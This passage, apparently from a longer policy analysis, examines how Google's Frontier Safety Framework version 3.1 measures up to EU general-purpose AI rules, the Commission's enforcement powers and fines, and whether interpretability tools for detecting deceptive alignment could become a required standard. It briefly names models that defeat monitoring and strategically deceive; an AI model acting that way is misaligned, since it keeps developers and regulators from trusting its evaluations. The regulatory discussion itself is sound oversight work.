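Some details in METR's template are its own suggestions, so departing from them is not necessarily a breach. Companies may also give the EU's AI Office fuller documents than they publish. But the European Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, require providers to assess systemic risk "continuously" throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. In version 3.1, the only test Google promises for a new frontier model comes before its first external release.

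The two sentences from the Framework matter less under these rules. The code calls for a description of both existing and planned safeguards, so saying only that research is under way would be a weak answer for models that defeat monitoring. Officials could ask what the research consisted of. Even if Google deleted its own promise about repeat assessments, it would still have to meet the European requirements for them.

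The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. If the Commission counted all of it, the maximum fine would be about $10.5 billion, more than ten thousand times California's limit for a single violation. For deceptive alignment, the power to evaluate models matters as much as the fine, because regulators would not have to accept Google's finding that a model was below a threshold.

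None of this yet obliges a developer to use interpretability. METR's summary of safety measures includes examples such as training data filtering, staged access and chain-of-thought transparency, and a developer could provide all three without examining a model's activations. The code does call for signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, and METR quotes its definition of that term as the forefront of research, going "beyond best practice". If probes or other tools proved reliable at detecting strategic deception, the Commission could argue that a framework without them no longer met the standard. That argument is difficult for now because the tools have no measured error rate.
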